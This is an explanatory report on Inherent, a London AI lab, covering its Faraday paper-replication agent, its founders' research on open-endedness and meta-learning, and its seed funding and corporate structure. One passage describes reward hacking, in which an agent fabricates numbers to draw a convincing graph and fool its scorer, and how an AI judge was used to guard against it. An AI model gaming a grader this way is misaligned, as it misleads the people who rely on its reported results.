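# Inherent, the London AI lab building Faraday

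## What Inherent is and the ideas needed to follow its work

Inherent is an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in London that builds AI systems to carry out scientific research. Tantum Collins, Edward Hughes, Louis Kirsch and Kaloyan Aleksiev founded it. It launched publicly in May 2026 with $50 million of seed funding, in a round co-led by the venture capital firms Index Ventures and Radical Ventures. Inherent states its mission in a job advert, *Member of Technical Staff (Infrastructure Engineer, Compute Infrastructure)*, as "to build AI that recursively self-improves to discover new knowledge". In recursive self-improvement, an AI system, or a lab using one, repeatedly improves its own ability to make further improvements. The company has so far published one research paper, in August 2026, about training a fairly small AI model to repeat experiments from other people's papers.

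### Two things called Faraday

In May 2026, "Faraday" referred to a system still in development. *Inherent*, the launch essay by the investor Index Ventures, described a way for people and self-improving AI to work together on hard scientific problems. Tech.eu's *London-based AI lab Inherent emerges from stealth with $50m raise* reported the launch in much the same terms. Rosenberg, a partner at Radical Ventures, made bolder claims in *The Race for Recursive Self-Improvement*. Writing in the present tense, he described Faraday as a kind of employee, able to find relevant papers, attend team meetings, run experiments, manage computing equipment and help with recruitment.

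The second meaning came with Inherent's post of 14 August, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026). Here Faraday is a single trained model with 27 billion parameters (a measure of size, explained below) that recreates a missing graph from a research paper. In the paper of the same name behind the post, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) report that an AI judge scored it higher on average than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They did not test it on meetings or recruitment, so their results are not about the system in the May announcements. The post blurs the two near its end, where Inherent writes that Faraday's improvements "compound through the entire company".

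Both are named after the physicist Michael Faraday, but the two launches used different episodes from his life. Index Ventures chose 1831, when he moved a magnet through a coil of wire and discovered electromagnetic induction. Inherent's August post used an episode from 1821, which suits the narrower agent better. A friend had asked Faraday to review the new field of electromagnetism, and he repeated other people's experiments to write the review. While doing so, he got a current-carrying wire to move around a magnet, which was the first electric motor.

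### The founders and a timeline

Three of the four founders came from Google DeepMind. Hughes trained as a theoretical physicist and is now Inherent's chief scientist, according to Foresight Institute's *Ed Hughes*. He and Kirsch led DeepMind's AI Scientist team. "AI Scientist" is the field's usual name for a system meant to do research with little human help. Collins led DeepMind's Meta-Research group, which built AI tools for the company's scientific and strategic decisions, and later worked on AI policy at the White House. Aleksiev was an early engineer at the AI company Reka, where he built the infrastructure for running its models, and has also worked at Microsoft.

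Radical Ventures' *Inherent* says Collins spent nearly a decade at DeepMind, whereas *Tantum Collins*, his page at his publisher Penguin Random House, says five years. The shorter figure fits his own profile, which lists him in government from 2021 and is reproduced in Founder Lodge's *Inherent* (2026).

- 2016: Collins begins to work on AI, and spends about five years at DeepMind before entering government.
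- 2021: Collins joins the US government, where his profile places him until 2025.
- 2023–24: Collins is due at Harvard as a fellow, according to GovAI's *Tantum Collins*, which suggests a break in his government service.
- March 2024: Hughes, while at DeepMind, begins a three-year visiting appointment at LSE, the London School of Economics.
- June 2025: Kirsch's doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research*, carries this date in the references of Falck and colleagues.
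- June 2025: Hughes is still at DeepMind in Air Street Press' *Edward Hughes (Google DeepMind) to speak at RAAIS 2025*.
- May 2026: Inherent announces itself, the $50 million round and the planned Faraday system.
- 14 August 2026: Inherent publishes its first paper and introduces the trained Faraday agent.
- December 2026: The August paper is still the lab's latest known publication.

### From a language model to an agent

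Inherent trained the Faraday agent on tasks that involve rerunning an experiment from a research paper to recreate a missing graph. For example, a paper might describe software that learns to recognise handwritten digits, and include a graph of its error rate falling as it trains on more example images. Someone removes that graph and gives the agent the rest of the paper, a computer and one hour to run the experiment again and redraw the graph from its own results.

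A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts which token, or short piece of text, is likely to come next. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process to write long passages of prose or computer code. Its predictions depend on numbers called parameters, or weights, which training adjusts little by little over a vast amount of text to improve the predictions. The number of parameters is a rough guide to a model's size. GPT-5.5 has perhaps 5 trillion, according to an estimate that Falck and colleagues cite. That would make it nearly 200 times as large as the Faraday agent.

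Running the experiment takes an agent, which is a language model in a loop with a computer. A language model alone could only describe the missing graph or guess at the curve. In an agent, the model writes a command, such as one to open the paper. Other software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's text, and the model then writes its next command. Each round is called a turn. On the digit task, the agent might use early turns to read the paper and find the images, and later ones to write a training program, run it, read the error message and fix the fault. All of this has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. If a long attempt overflows the Faraday agent's window, the attempt ends and the judge marks whatever the agent has produced.

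The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools and working environment. Inherent deliberately keeps its harness simple. The Faraday agent has five tools that let it edit files, read files, list folders, search files for a phrase, and run commands in a shell (a text interface for operating a computer). It works inside a container, an isolated space on a machine, which already contains the paper and some common research software.

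The same model can do better in one harness than in another, so a fair comparison has to name both the model and the harness. Falck and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness and Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code. They shortened these names to "Codex" and "Claude". "Codex" is easy to misread because the Faraday agent also uses Codex as a tool.

Some harnesses do more than pass commands back and forth. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, keeps a collection of candidate programs, has a language model alter the promising ones, scores the results and repeats the process. That works when there is a score to raise. The agent with the missing graph has no such score, because it cannot see the original to measure how close it has come. Falck and colleagues give this as one reason such harnesses do not naturally suit replication, and they tried to put the skill into the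 model's parameters instead.

A coding agent, such as Codex or Claude Code, is an agent built to write and run software. The Faraday agent uses Codex much as a human researcher might. It sends a written request through its shell, Codex writes and runs the code, and the Faraday agent receives a transcript of the work. It can also set Codex a deadline, continue an earlier session or run several sessions at once. On the digit task, the Faraday agent could choose which training-set sizes to compare and how many repeats to run within the hour, leave the programming to Codex, and then check whether the results are relevant to the paper's claim.

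### How training changes an agent

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. It starts with the instructions and normally ends when the agent stops calling tools or runs out of time. Two rollouts of the same task can go very differently, because the model chooses among likely tokens partly at random and an early choice affects everything after it. One might test six sizes of training set while another spends forty minutes on a broken download. Falck and colleagues therefore ran each agent eight times on every task and averaged the scores.

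Reinforcement learning uses such scores to adjust the model, so nobody has to show the agent a correct solution. Suppose eight rollouts of the digit task produce three sound experiments with high scores and five poor ones. The training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the steps in the three good rollouts become slightly more likely and the steps in the other five slightly less likely. It then repeats this many times on other tasks.

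The score therefore matters a great deal. A computer can check the answers to many mathematics problems and run tests on software, but there is no equivalent check for replication. If the score measured only visual likeness, an agent could earn a high one by drawing a convincing falling curve from invented numbers. That would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. To guard against this, Inherent used another AI as a judge and gave it the agent's code and the record of its work as well as the finished graph.

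Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, and any later training is called post-training. Falck and colleagues took Qwen3.6-27B, whose parameters anyone can download, and post-trained it with reinforcement learning on 242 replication tasks. The original Qwen model was the weakest agent in their comparison, even though it had the same harness and the same access to Codex, a powerful coding agent.

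### What it means to replicate a paper

Replicating a result means running the experiment again to see whether the same result appears. Falck and colleagues start from the physicist David Deutsch's view that a good explanation is hard to vary, so evidence against it refutes it, whereas a worse explanation could be adjusted to fit. Experiments can refute an explanation only if they give the same result when repeated, within the limits of measurement and chance. Many do not, and the paper refers to a replication crisis in the sciences that extends to machine learning.

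Rerunning the original code is easier than replicating a result from the paper alone, but it is a weaker test. If the digit researchers had published their program, an agent could run it and get the graph within minutes, confirming that the program produces the graph. But if the researchers had accidentally let some test images into the training set, the rerun would repeat the mistake. A replicator who has only the paper must write a new program. If its results match the original's, that is better evidence that the claim holds beyond one program.

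Tests of AI agents fall between these extremes. According to Falck and colleagues, in one existing test the agent receives a finished reproduction and only has to judge it. In others, it receives the original code to run, or most of a working program with parts blanked out. The more the agent receives, the easier it is to grade the outcome and the less the test measures replication. In Inherent's tasks, the agent receives the paper without the graph and none of the authors' code, but it has internet access.

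Working from the paper is hard because papers are incomplete. Falck and colleagues compare writing one to lossy compression, which shrinks a photograph file by permanently discarding detail. The digit paper might give the design of the software and its final error rates but omit how the researchers scaled the images, how fast they let the parameters change or when they stopped training. Some of these details are common knowledge to specialists, but others may have mattered without the authors noticing. In its post, Inherent emphasises that authors also leave out the failures that led them to what worked. The replicator has to guess, test the guess on a small scale and use the result to guess again.

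The one-hour limit adds to the difficulty. If the original experiment took a week, the agent has to choose how to shrink it. Using fewer images at each point would probably leave the falling curve visible, but using only one training-set size would produce no curve.

A failed replication is hard to interpret because either the paper or the replicator may be at fault. The Faraday agent failed to replicate several papers whose results Falck and colleagues trust, and they do not treat any of its failures as evidence against the original research.

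Inherent wants its AI to make discoveries, but it is starting with replication. In their paper, Falck and colleagues argue that the skills needed to fill in missing details "may be" the same as those needed to design a new experiment, and that many human researchers start out by repeating known results. But a replicator starts with a question that somebody else has already found worth asking, and usually knows roughly what the answer should look like. Index Ventures raised this problem in May, when it complained that AI systems learn to give good answers but not to work out which questions deserve one. Inherent proposes to close the gap gradually, first by removing more than a single graph from each paper and eventually by giving the agent papers that nobody has written.

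## The founders' research before Inherent

Edward Hughes was working on how AI could find worthwhile questions well before Index Ventures raised the problem. In a June 2025 talk, he predicted that AI systems would start to define problems as well as solve them, according to Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025). The term open-endedness comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers simulate evolution on computers. Evolution keeps producing new kinds of creature without having a target, and these researchers wanted software that would do the same.

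### The case against aiming at a goal

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two researchers from that tradition, set out the best-known argument for searching without a fixed goal in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They argue that an ambitious invention depends on earlier inventions, or "stepping stones", that often look nothing like it. Engineers developed graphics chips, for example, to draw video games, and AI researchers later found that they were well suited to training neural networks. A funder in the 1990s who backed only projects that resembled AI would have passed over the chips.

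Software can fall into the same trap if it searches by making small changes and keeping those that raise a score. Suppose a simulated robot in a maze scores points for reducing its straight-line distance to the exit. It may enter a dead end beside the exit and stay there, because every way out first takes it farther away. Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and rewards the robot for doing something it has not done before. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues cite POET, a 2019 system that trains many agents on terrains that also evolve, as evidence for stepping stones in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). POET sometimes moves an agent from one terrain to another, and some agents eventually crossed terrains that direct training could not teach them to cross.

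The main difficulty with the argument is that most new things are worthless. Unlike a robot in a small maze, which soon runs out of useless places to visit, a program exploring mathematics can always find more useless theorems. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system working on all of mathematics or all proteins may get lost in obscure theorems or useless proteins, and they call it an open problem to steer such a system without ending its open-endedness. Someone has to decide which novelties to pursue, and that brings back something like a goal. The history of invention also supports the argument less than it first appears to. The engineers who built graphics chips were not aiming at AI, but they did have a goal, faster graphics. Their example supports having many people pursue different goals at least as well as it supports having no goal.

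Inherent's August paper uses Stanley and Lehman's argument to explain why the lab did not train the Faraday agent to raise its scores on existing research benchmarks. Falck and colleagues accept that chasing a score worked for AlphaEvolve and FunSearch, another DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, because a higher score on those systems' problems required a valuable new idea. But they expect this approach to reach a limit, since the improvements it finds rarely help with anything else. They had an AI judge score each replication, so the agent is still trained to raise a score. In its strongest form, Stanley and Lehman's argument would count against that too. Inherent's choice is easier to defend on the narrower ground that its score rewards a skill the agent could use on many problems, without fixing in advance what it should discover.

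### A definition of open-endedness

Hughes and seven DeepMind colleagues turned Stanley and Lehman's idea into a formal definition of open-endedness. They imagine a system that produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or research papers, and an observer who tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are novel and learnable.

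Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let 𝔼 denote an average over chance. The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, then for every future artifact there is a still later one that is harder to predict. The system is learnable if

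$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

This means that seeing more of the series always makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

Their example of a system that passes is a research lab whose papers a student elsewhere reads in order. A student who knew only Newton's mechanics would struggle to predict Maxwell's equations and would find quantum mechanics more surprising still, but each paper would help with the ones after it. A television showing random static fails. With invented error figures, the two cases look like this:

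| Observer has seen | Lab: paper 4 | Lab: paper 5 | Lab: paper 6 | TV: frame 4 | TV: frame 5 | TV: frame 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 artifact | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 artifacts | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 artifacts | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The lab's figures rise along each row, so its papers are novel, and they fall down each column, so the papers are learnable. The television's figures also fall down each column at first, as the viewer learns how often each shade appears. But they are flat along each row because no frame is harder to predict than another, so the frames are not novel. A television that keeps switching to an arbitrary new kind of static may surprise the viewer with each change, but it is not learnable because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next.

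The learnability condition is the main advance on an earlier definition of open-endedness. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud and colleagues, 2023) required only that a process keep producing something the observer considers new. Under that definition, a television showing static would be open-ended to a viewer who considered every screen new.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, passes the 2024 test. During training it kept finding strategies that beat human experts, and the experts could improve by studying its play, although none of this applied outside Go. The language models of 2024 had much broader abilities but failed the test. They had learned from a fixed body of text, so an observer who had fully modelled that text would eventually find nothing new in what they wrote.

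Hughes and colleagues argued that superhuman AI would need to be open-ended, because it would have to discover things that no human had. They doubted that anyone could efficiently collect a fixed dataset that taught this skill, since people seldom record how their ideas developed. They also expected progress from scaling up training on existing data to level off soon. That forecast is hard to judge by later progress, because developers have since trained their agents heavily with reinforcement learning.

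One objection is that the definition depends on the observer, so "open-ended" may describe the person watching more than the system. In Go, for example, someone who already knew the perfect strategy would never find a program's play novel, while an average player would at some point be unable to learn from it. Hughes and colleagues reply that once the observer is fixed, researchers can test the claim by measuring how well that observer predicts the artifacts. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions approached Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable explanation and favours simpler ones.

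The first reply is sound, but it leaves open the choice of observer, and a lab could choose one who is easily surprised. The second is little help in practice because no real observer can carry out Solomonoff induction. For safety reasons, the paper gives priority to human observers. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, the system stops being open-ended for them and they can't oversee it properly.

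Other researchers have used the definition. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) criticises its subjectivity but adopts it as a good fit for machine learning and a useful way to organise the risks. *ROTATE* (2025) applies the two formulas to a method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates.

### An agent that adapts within minutes

Hughes's LSE page lists a physics doctorate from Queen Mary University of London, on applications of string theory to particle scattering, and a post as staff research engineer at DeepMind. Foresight Institute adds that he wrote the final implementation of Genie 1, a model that generates interactive worlds, and contributed to AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems. The project with the clearest influence on Inherent was AdA, an agent that DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained to master unfamiliar games by trial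 and error (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). Hughes and Feryal Behbahani led the team and set its research vision.

AdA plays in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world that it sees from a first-person view. Each task has a goal and a set of rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The software can hide some or all of a rule, so AdA has to experiment, and a wrong combination may destroy an object it needs. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, then the world resets, but AdA keeps its memory. It can use one trial to find out how the rules work and the next to reach the goal faster.

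The team trained the single-player version of AdA, which has 353 million parameters, on a pool of 25 billion tasks. Most tasks in such a pool are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so the training software kept choosing tasks at the edge of its ability. Agents that trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse. During testing the team left AdA's parameters unchanged, so any improvement had to come from its memory of earlier trials.

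AdA's scores improved with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On 30 other tasks that the team wrote by hand, AdA improved with practice about as quickly as human players did. Their scores are harder to compare because the players reported a lag that may have held them back. AdA also failed some tasks that people could solve, including one that required it to use one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training, so its ability to adapt did not extend far beyond the kinds of task it had practised.

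AdA agents did worse when the team reduced the pool of training tasks from 25 billion to 200 million, especially on the tasks where their scores were lowest. A larger model's scores fell more than a smaller one's. Falck and colleagues credit this line of research with showing that an agent learns to generalise if it trains on a vast and varied set of tasks. Yet they trained the Faraday agent on only 242 tasks, and even AdA's reduced pool was more than 800,000 times as large. The Faraday agent also had a very different starting point, as a language model that had already learned from a huge amount of text. AdA's results are therefore a reason to try broad training, but they are not evidence that 242 tasks are enough.

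Hughes and colleagues later used AdA to show that a system can be open-ended for a limited time. AdA's new abilities began to level off after about a month of training because the variety of tasks and the size of its neural network were limited.

### Kirsch and learning how to learn

AdA's ability to improve without changes to its parameters is an example of meta-learning, Louis Kirsch's speciality. In ordinary machine learning, a person designs the rule by which a model learns from examples or rewards, but in meta-learning a computer learns that rule as well. An inner loop learns a particular task, and an outer loop uses the results from many tasks to improve how the inner loop learns.

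Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, tested whether a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, could acquire a general way of learning if nobody built one in. This required thousands of tasks, which they made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task they scrambled the pixels of every image in the same random way and shuffled the labels, so that the correct label for a 3 might be 8. The Transformer saw the images one at a time, each followed by its label, and had to predict the next label. Training minimised

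$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_{j} l\big(f_\theta(D_{1:j-1},x_j),\,y_j\big)\right]$$

Here D is a task, x_j is an image and y_j its label. The Transformer f, with parameters θ, predicts the label using the earlier examples D₁ to D_{j−1}, and l measures the error. The sum includes the error at every step, so it is lower for a Transformer that learns from few examples.

The number of training tasks affected what the Transformer learned. With only a few, it memorised them, and seeing more examples during a test did not help. With more tasks, it used the examples to recognise which familiar task it was facing. A large enough Transformer began to learn unfamiliar tasks once it had trained on at least 8,192 tasks. It could learn to sort pictures of clothing after training only on digits.

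After 99 labelled pictures of clothing, the Transformer predicted the next label correctly 62% of the time. A network trained on the same pictures by standard gradient descent, adjusting its parameters after each one, reached 51%. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the Transformer reached only 19%, compared with 10% for guessing. An earlier method of Kirsch's with more built-in structure did better on both sets. The paper is good evidence that a general learning method can emerge from enough varied tasks, though the method was still weak.

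Kirsch did this work at Google Research and at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute where Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of self-improving AI, supervised his doctorate. A copy of his personal web page describes Kirsch as a research scientist at Google DeepMind and lists an earlier master's degree from University College London. The Università della Svizzera italiana accepted his thesis, *Automating AI Research*, on 3 June 2025. In it, Kirsch (2025) argues that the ability to improve its own learning algorithm might be the only capability that human researchers need to give an AI, because the AI could then discover the rest.

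He acknowledges that meta-learning alone does not achieve this, since people still have to design the outer loop. A third loop could learn the second, but people would still have to design the third. He therefore tried to do without a designed outer loop. His networks changed their own parameters, and a simple rule gave more running time to the versions that performed better.

Starting from random parameters, the networks learned within about 40 rounds to choose the better of two simulated slot machines. They did no better than a method that made random changes and kept the good ones. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster than that method and kept the pole up for about 100 steps. Kirsch notes that the system then settled on a fixed solution, so it did not show open-ended recursive self-improvement. He also leaves open whether the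 rule for sharing out running time is a simple kind of outer loop.

The thesis ends with a plan to build an AI Scientist from a large language model. Developers would first prompt the model to do research, then train it on records such as code, chat messages and experiment logs. Finally, they would use reinforcement learning, with rewards based on benchmark results, AI reviews of its reports, or how much it learned from its own experiments. The AI Scientist could also work on its own code, notes and parameters. Inherent has since tried the reinforcement learning step on replication tasks.

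Other researchers have taken the broader idea further. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* describes The AI Scientist, a system that covers the whole process from choosing an idea to reviewing the finished paper. In March 2026, the University of British Columbia's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* reported that one of the system's papers, written entirely by AI, had passed peer review for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. But Shengran Hu, a doctoral student at the university, still described having the system improve itself as a direction for future work.

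### Cooperation, government and infrastructure

Hughes and Tantum Collins met through cooperative AI, Index Ventures reports. This field studies how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. Both men co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), an eight-author paper led by Allan Dafoe. Hughes continued this work with AdA, and a second version of the agent trained on two-player tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, two copies of this version learned to divide the work and did much better than one copy with a partner that acted at random. Foresight Institute lists Hughes as an adviser to the Cooperative AI Foundation.

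Collins has also long been interested in how organisations work. He co-wrote *Team of Teams* (2015) with the retired US general Stanley McChrystal. The bestseller argues that technological change demands new ways of organising people. At DeepMind he was an aide to the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, on research and strategy before leading the Meta-Research group. His Founder Lodge profile does not explain how that group's tools worked or whether the company's decisions improved. He brought his interest in organisations to Inherent, whose founders regard the design of their own organisation as a research problem.

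Collins worked on AI policy for the National Security Council and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy from 2021 to 2025, according to the same Founder Lodge profile. He helped establish the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also co-wrote the first US national security memorandum on AI.

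Kaloyan Aleksiev's background is in engineering. He worked at Microsoft and at Reka, where Radical Ventures says he was one of the first machine learning engineers. Neither Radical Ventures nor Index Ventures gives dates for these jobs. His experience building systems to run models is relevant to training Inherent's agent, because every rollout needs a share of a powerful chip. Falck and colleagues name him as the infrastructure lead for that work.

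## The funding round of May 2026

Inherent raised $50 million in a seed round, which is usually a young company's first large sale of shares to outside investors. Many companies raise seed money before they have a product or revenue, and raise a "Series A" once they have something working to show. Index Ventures and Radical Ventures co-led the round. Lead investors normally negotiate the terms and put in the most money, and the other investors join on those terms. Inherent has not said how much each investor put in.

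The announcement also took the lab out of stealth, the period in which a start-up hires staff and meets investors without publicising its plans. Stealth hides a company's ideas from competitors but makes recruitment harder, so many start-ups announce themselves when they have money to hire with.

### Date, stage and valuation

Inherent most likely launched on Thursday 28 May 2026, when its chief executive, Tantum Collins, posted the news. The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* (2026) put the launch on Wednesday, which would be 27 May. Tech.eu covered it on 29 May. Index Ventures' launch essay is dated 31 May, but UKTN's *London-based AI lab Inherent emerges from stealth with £40m raise* quoted it on 29 May.

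Raising.fi's *Inherent Secures $50 Million to Advance AI-Native Science* (2026) called the round a Series A led by Index Ventures, with Radical Ventures taking part. But Rosenberg described Radical's stake as a seed investment, and Index wrote that it led the seed round alongside Radical. The "£40m" in UKTN's headline is also too high, since the article converts the sum to £37.2 million.

Neither lead investor disclosed a valuation, the price that a round puts on the whole company, so outsiders cannot work out how much of Inherent the founders sold. For example, the company would be worth $250 million, including the new money, if the investors received 20% of the shares, or $500 million if they received 10%.

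### Who invested

*Inherent Raises $50 Million Seed Round To Build AI Agents*, by Chowdhry, gives the fullest list of investors. Besides the two leads, it names the funds NVentures, Ex/Ante, Metaplanet, Macroscopic Ventures and Mythos Ventures. NVentures is the venture arm of Nvidia, which makes the chips that Inherent's agents run on.

Seven individuals also invested:

- Charlie Songhurst, a technology investor who once ran corporate strategy at Microsoft
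- Mike Chalfen, a London venture capitalist
- David Luan, a co-founder of the AI agent company Adept
- Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast with many AI researchers among its guests
- Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models
- Jakob Foerster, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford
- Max Jaderberg, a former DeepMind researcher who moved to the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs

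Jaderberg and Foerster have both done this kind of research. Jaderberg co-wrote DeepMind's 2021 paper on training agents in the first version of XLand, the simulated world later used for AdA. Foerster and Sam Devlin, who now works at Inherent, co-wrote *Hyperagents*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that modify themselves.

Two of the funds have clear links to AI safety. Metaplanet is the investment firm of Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which both work on dangers from advanced AI. Macroscopic Ventures invests in companies and makes grants to reduce risks from AI. Under an earlier name, it provided the founding money for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which Edward Hughes advises. Ex/Ante focuses on a related area, technology that protects privacy and personal autonomy.

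Index Ventures says that Inherent's early hires and individual investors include people with expertise in technical safety and in democratic uses of AI, but it does not name them. Investors who care about safety can influence a company informally, but to block a decision they would need formal rights, such as a board seat or a veto attached to their shares. Inherent has not published its shareholders' rights.

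UKTN counts Matt Clifford among the company's backers, but Chowdhry and Index Ventures list him only as an adviser. Clifford co-founded Entrepreneurs First, which helps people start technology companies, and used to advise the British prime minister on AI. He helped organise the government's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Inherent describes itself as a public benefit corporation, an American type of for-profit company that also commits to a wider purpose. Delaware, where most venture-backed American companies register, has a typical version of the law. It requires such a company to name at least one specific public benefit in its founding document. The directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit.

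Suppose Inherent could earn more by selling Faraday to laboratories as a replacement for junior scientists than as a tool to improve those scientists' work. Directors of an ordinary company could often defend the less profitable plan as good for shareholders in the long run, because courts give them a lot of discretion. They have less discretion when they sell the company for cash, since Delaware courts then generally expect them to seek the best price. Directors of a public benefit corporation can give weight to the scientists' interests even then.

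But the law does not require them to choose the second plan. If the directors are well informed and have no personal stake, a court will accept almost any balance that a sensible person could approve. Employees, customers and the public cannot sue over it. Only shareholders can, and in a private company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but it only has to send the report to shareholders. Shareholders can also vote to drop the status, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024.

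Collins's reasons for the structure have more to do with working life than with dangerous AI. According to Radical Ventures' summary of a podcast interview with him, the structure legally allows Inherent to put fairness in internal decisions and the daily experience of its staff ahead of shareholders' best interests. Collins cites the Industrial Revolution and the gig economy as cases where greater efficiency made work worse for the people doing it, and he wants to avoid repeating that as AI takes on more of the work. Inherent has not published the specific benefit named in its founding document, so it is unclear whether its directors have any formal commitment on safety.

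The structure is less unusual for a venture-backed AI lab than The Next Web suggests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's for-profit business.

### Where the company is registered

Official records show a British company, Inherent Laboratories Ltd, but British law has no public benefit corporation. The most likely explanation is a common arrangement in which an American parent company owns a British subsidiary that employs the staff. None of the launch announcements mentions an American state, so it is unknown where the parent, if there is one, is registered.

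The British company applied for two trade marks in the days before the launch. It applied for "FARADAY" in Britain on 21 May, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/033* (2026). Five days later it applied for "INHERENT" in the United States. TrademarkDir's *INHERENT Trademark*, a copy of that filing, gives the owner's address as Altrincham, near Manchester. Inherent says in a job advert that its staff work in person at the lab in King's Cross, London.

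Both applications cover software, computer hardware and research services in fields from drug development to agriculture. Lawyers usually draft such lists broadly to keep a company's options open, so the mention of hardware is weak evidence that Inherent plans to make any. The British application suggests that the company wants to use Faraday as a product name.

If the British company turned out to be the top company in the group, its directors would have a different duty. Under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, they must promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, normally its shareholders. They must also consider employees, the community and the environment, but those interests do not rank equally with the members'. A British company can write a wider purpose into its articles of association, its governing rules, which could give its directors much the same freedom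 that Collins describes.

### How the round compares

The sum is large for a seed round but modest for an AI lab with Inherent's ambitions. The table compares it with the first rounds of four other companies that want to automate scientific research or AI hardware design. The companies or their investors announced these figures.

| Company | Announced | Seed funding | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lila Sciences | March 2025 | $200 million | AI that designs experiments and runs them in automated laboratories |
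| Periodic Labs | September 2025 | $300 million | AI scientists with their own laboratories, starting with new materials |
| Edison Scientific | December 2025 | $70 million | AI agents that carry out research, especially in biology |
| Ricursive Intelligence | December 2025 | $35 million | AI that designs the chips on which AI runs |
| Inherent | May 2026 | $50 million | Self-improving AI that makes discoveries together with people |

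Lila raised four times as much as Inherent, and Periodic six times as much, but both have to pay for robots, instruments and laboratory space. Inherent's work so far has needed only computers. Edison is a closer comparison because it mainly builds software, and its round was 40% larger than Inherent's.

Ricursive announced a $35 million seed round and, within about two months, another $300 million, so a seed round can be a poor guide to how much money a company will have. Inherent could also raise more if investors like its early results, but it would have to sell more of the company.

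The Next Web describes Inherent's launch as one of Europe's largest in 2026 by an AI company leaving stealth, but gives no ranking. Inherent may compete for researchers with Ineffable Intelligence, a London lab founded by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. Ineffable aims to build AI that learns mainly from its own experience. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind, InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the lab added six cofounders in September 2026, including veterans of Google DeepMind.

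In his post announcing the Inherent deal, Rosenberg noted that Orbital Industries, another company in Radical Ventures' portfolio, had also just raised $50 million. Orbital's round was a Series B, two stages later than a seed round, and the company already had a product, a family of liquid coolants for computer servers. Investors gave Inherent the same amount before it had published any research, mostly on the strength of the founders' record and their plan.

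Rosenberg argues that Inherent could overtake even the labs with the most resources if each improvement to Faraday speeds up the whole company. Inherent would have far less computing power than those labs, so it matters how much the $50 million can buy.

### What $50 million buys

Inherent had at least eleven staff in August 2026. Its paper from that month lists eleven authors, all at the company, including the four founders. The total was probably higher, since author lists normally leave out people in recruitment or finance and anyone working on other projects. Inherent also calls itself "fast-growing" in an advert for people to build AI scientist agents, so an average of 25 people over two years is a reasonable assumption for a rough budget.

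Two London jobs advertised in autumn 2026 give a guide to pay. The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* offers £96,000 to £115,000 a year, and ARIA's *Scaling Inference Lab Director* offers £120,000. Both employers rely heavily on public money, and a venture-backed lab competing with DeepMind for researchers probably has to pay more. The lower estimate below assumes an average salary of £120,000, and the higher one assumes £240,000. Both add 30% for employer taxes, pensions, office space and equipment, and use UKTN's exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound.

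- **Lower pay:** £156,000 per person a year comes to £7.8 million for 25 people over two years, or about $10.5 million. That leaves $39.5 million.
- **Higher pay:** £312,000 per person a year comes to £15.6 million, or about $21 million. That leaves $29 million.

The next table shows how many hours Inherent could rent Nvidia H200 graphics chips (GPUs), the type it used for the August work, if it spent all its remaining money on them. Rental prices vary with the supplier and the length of the contract, so the table uses three assumed prices.

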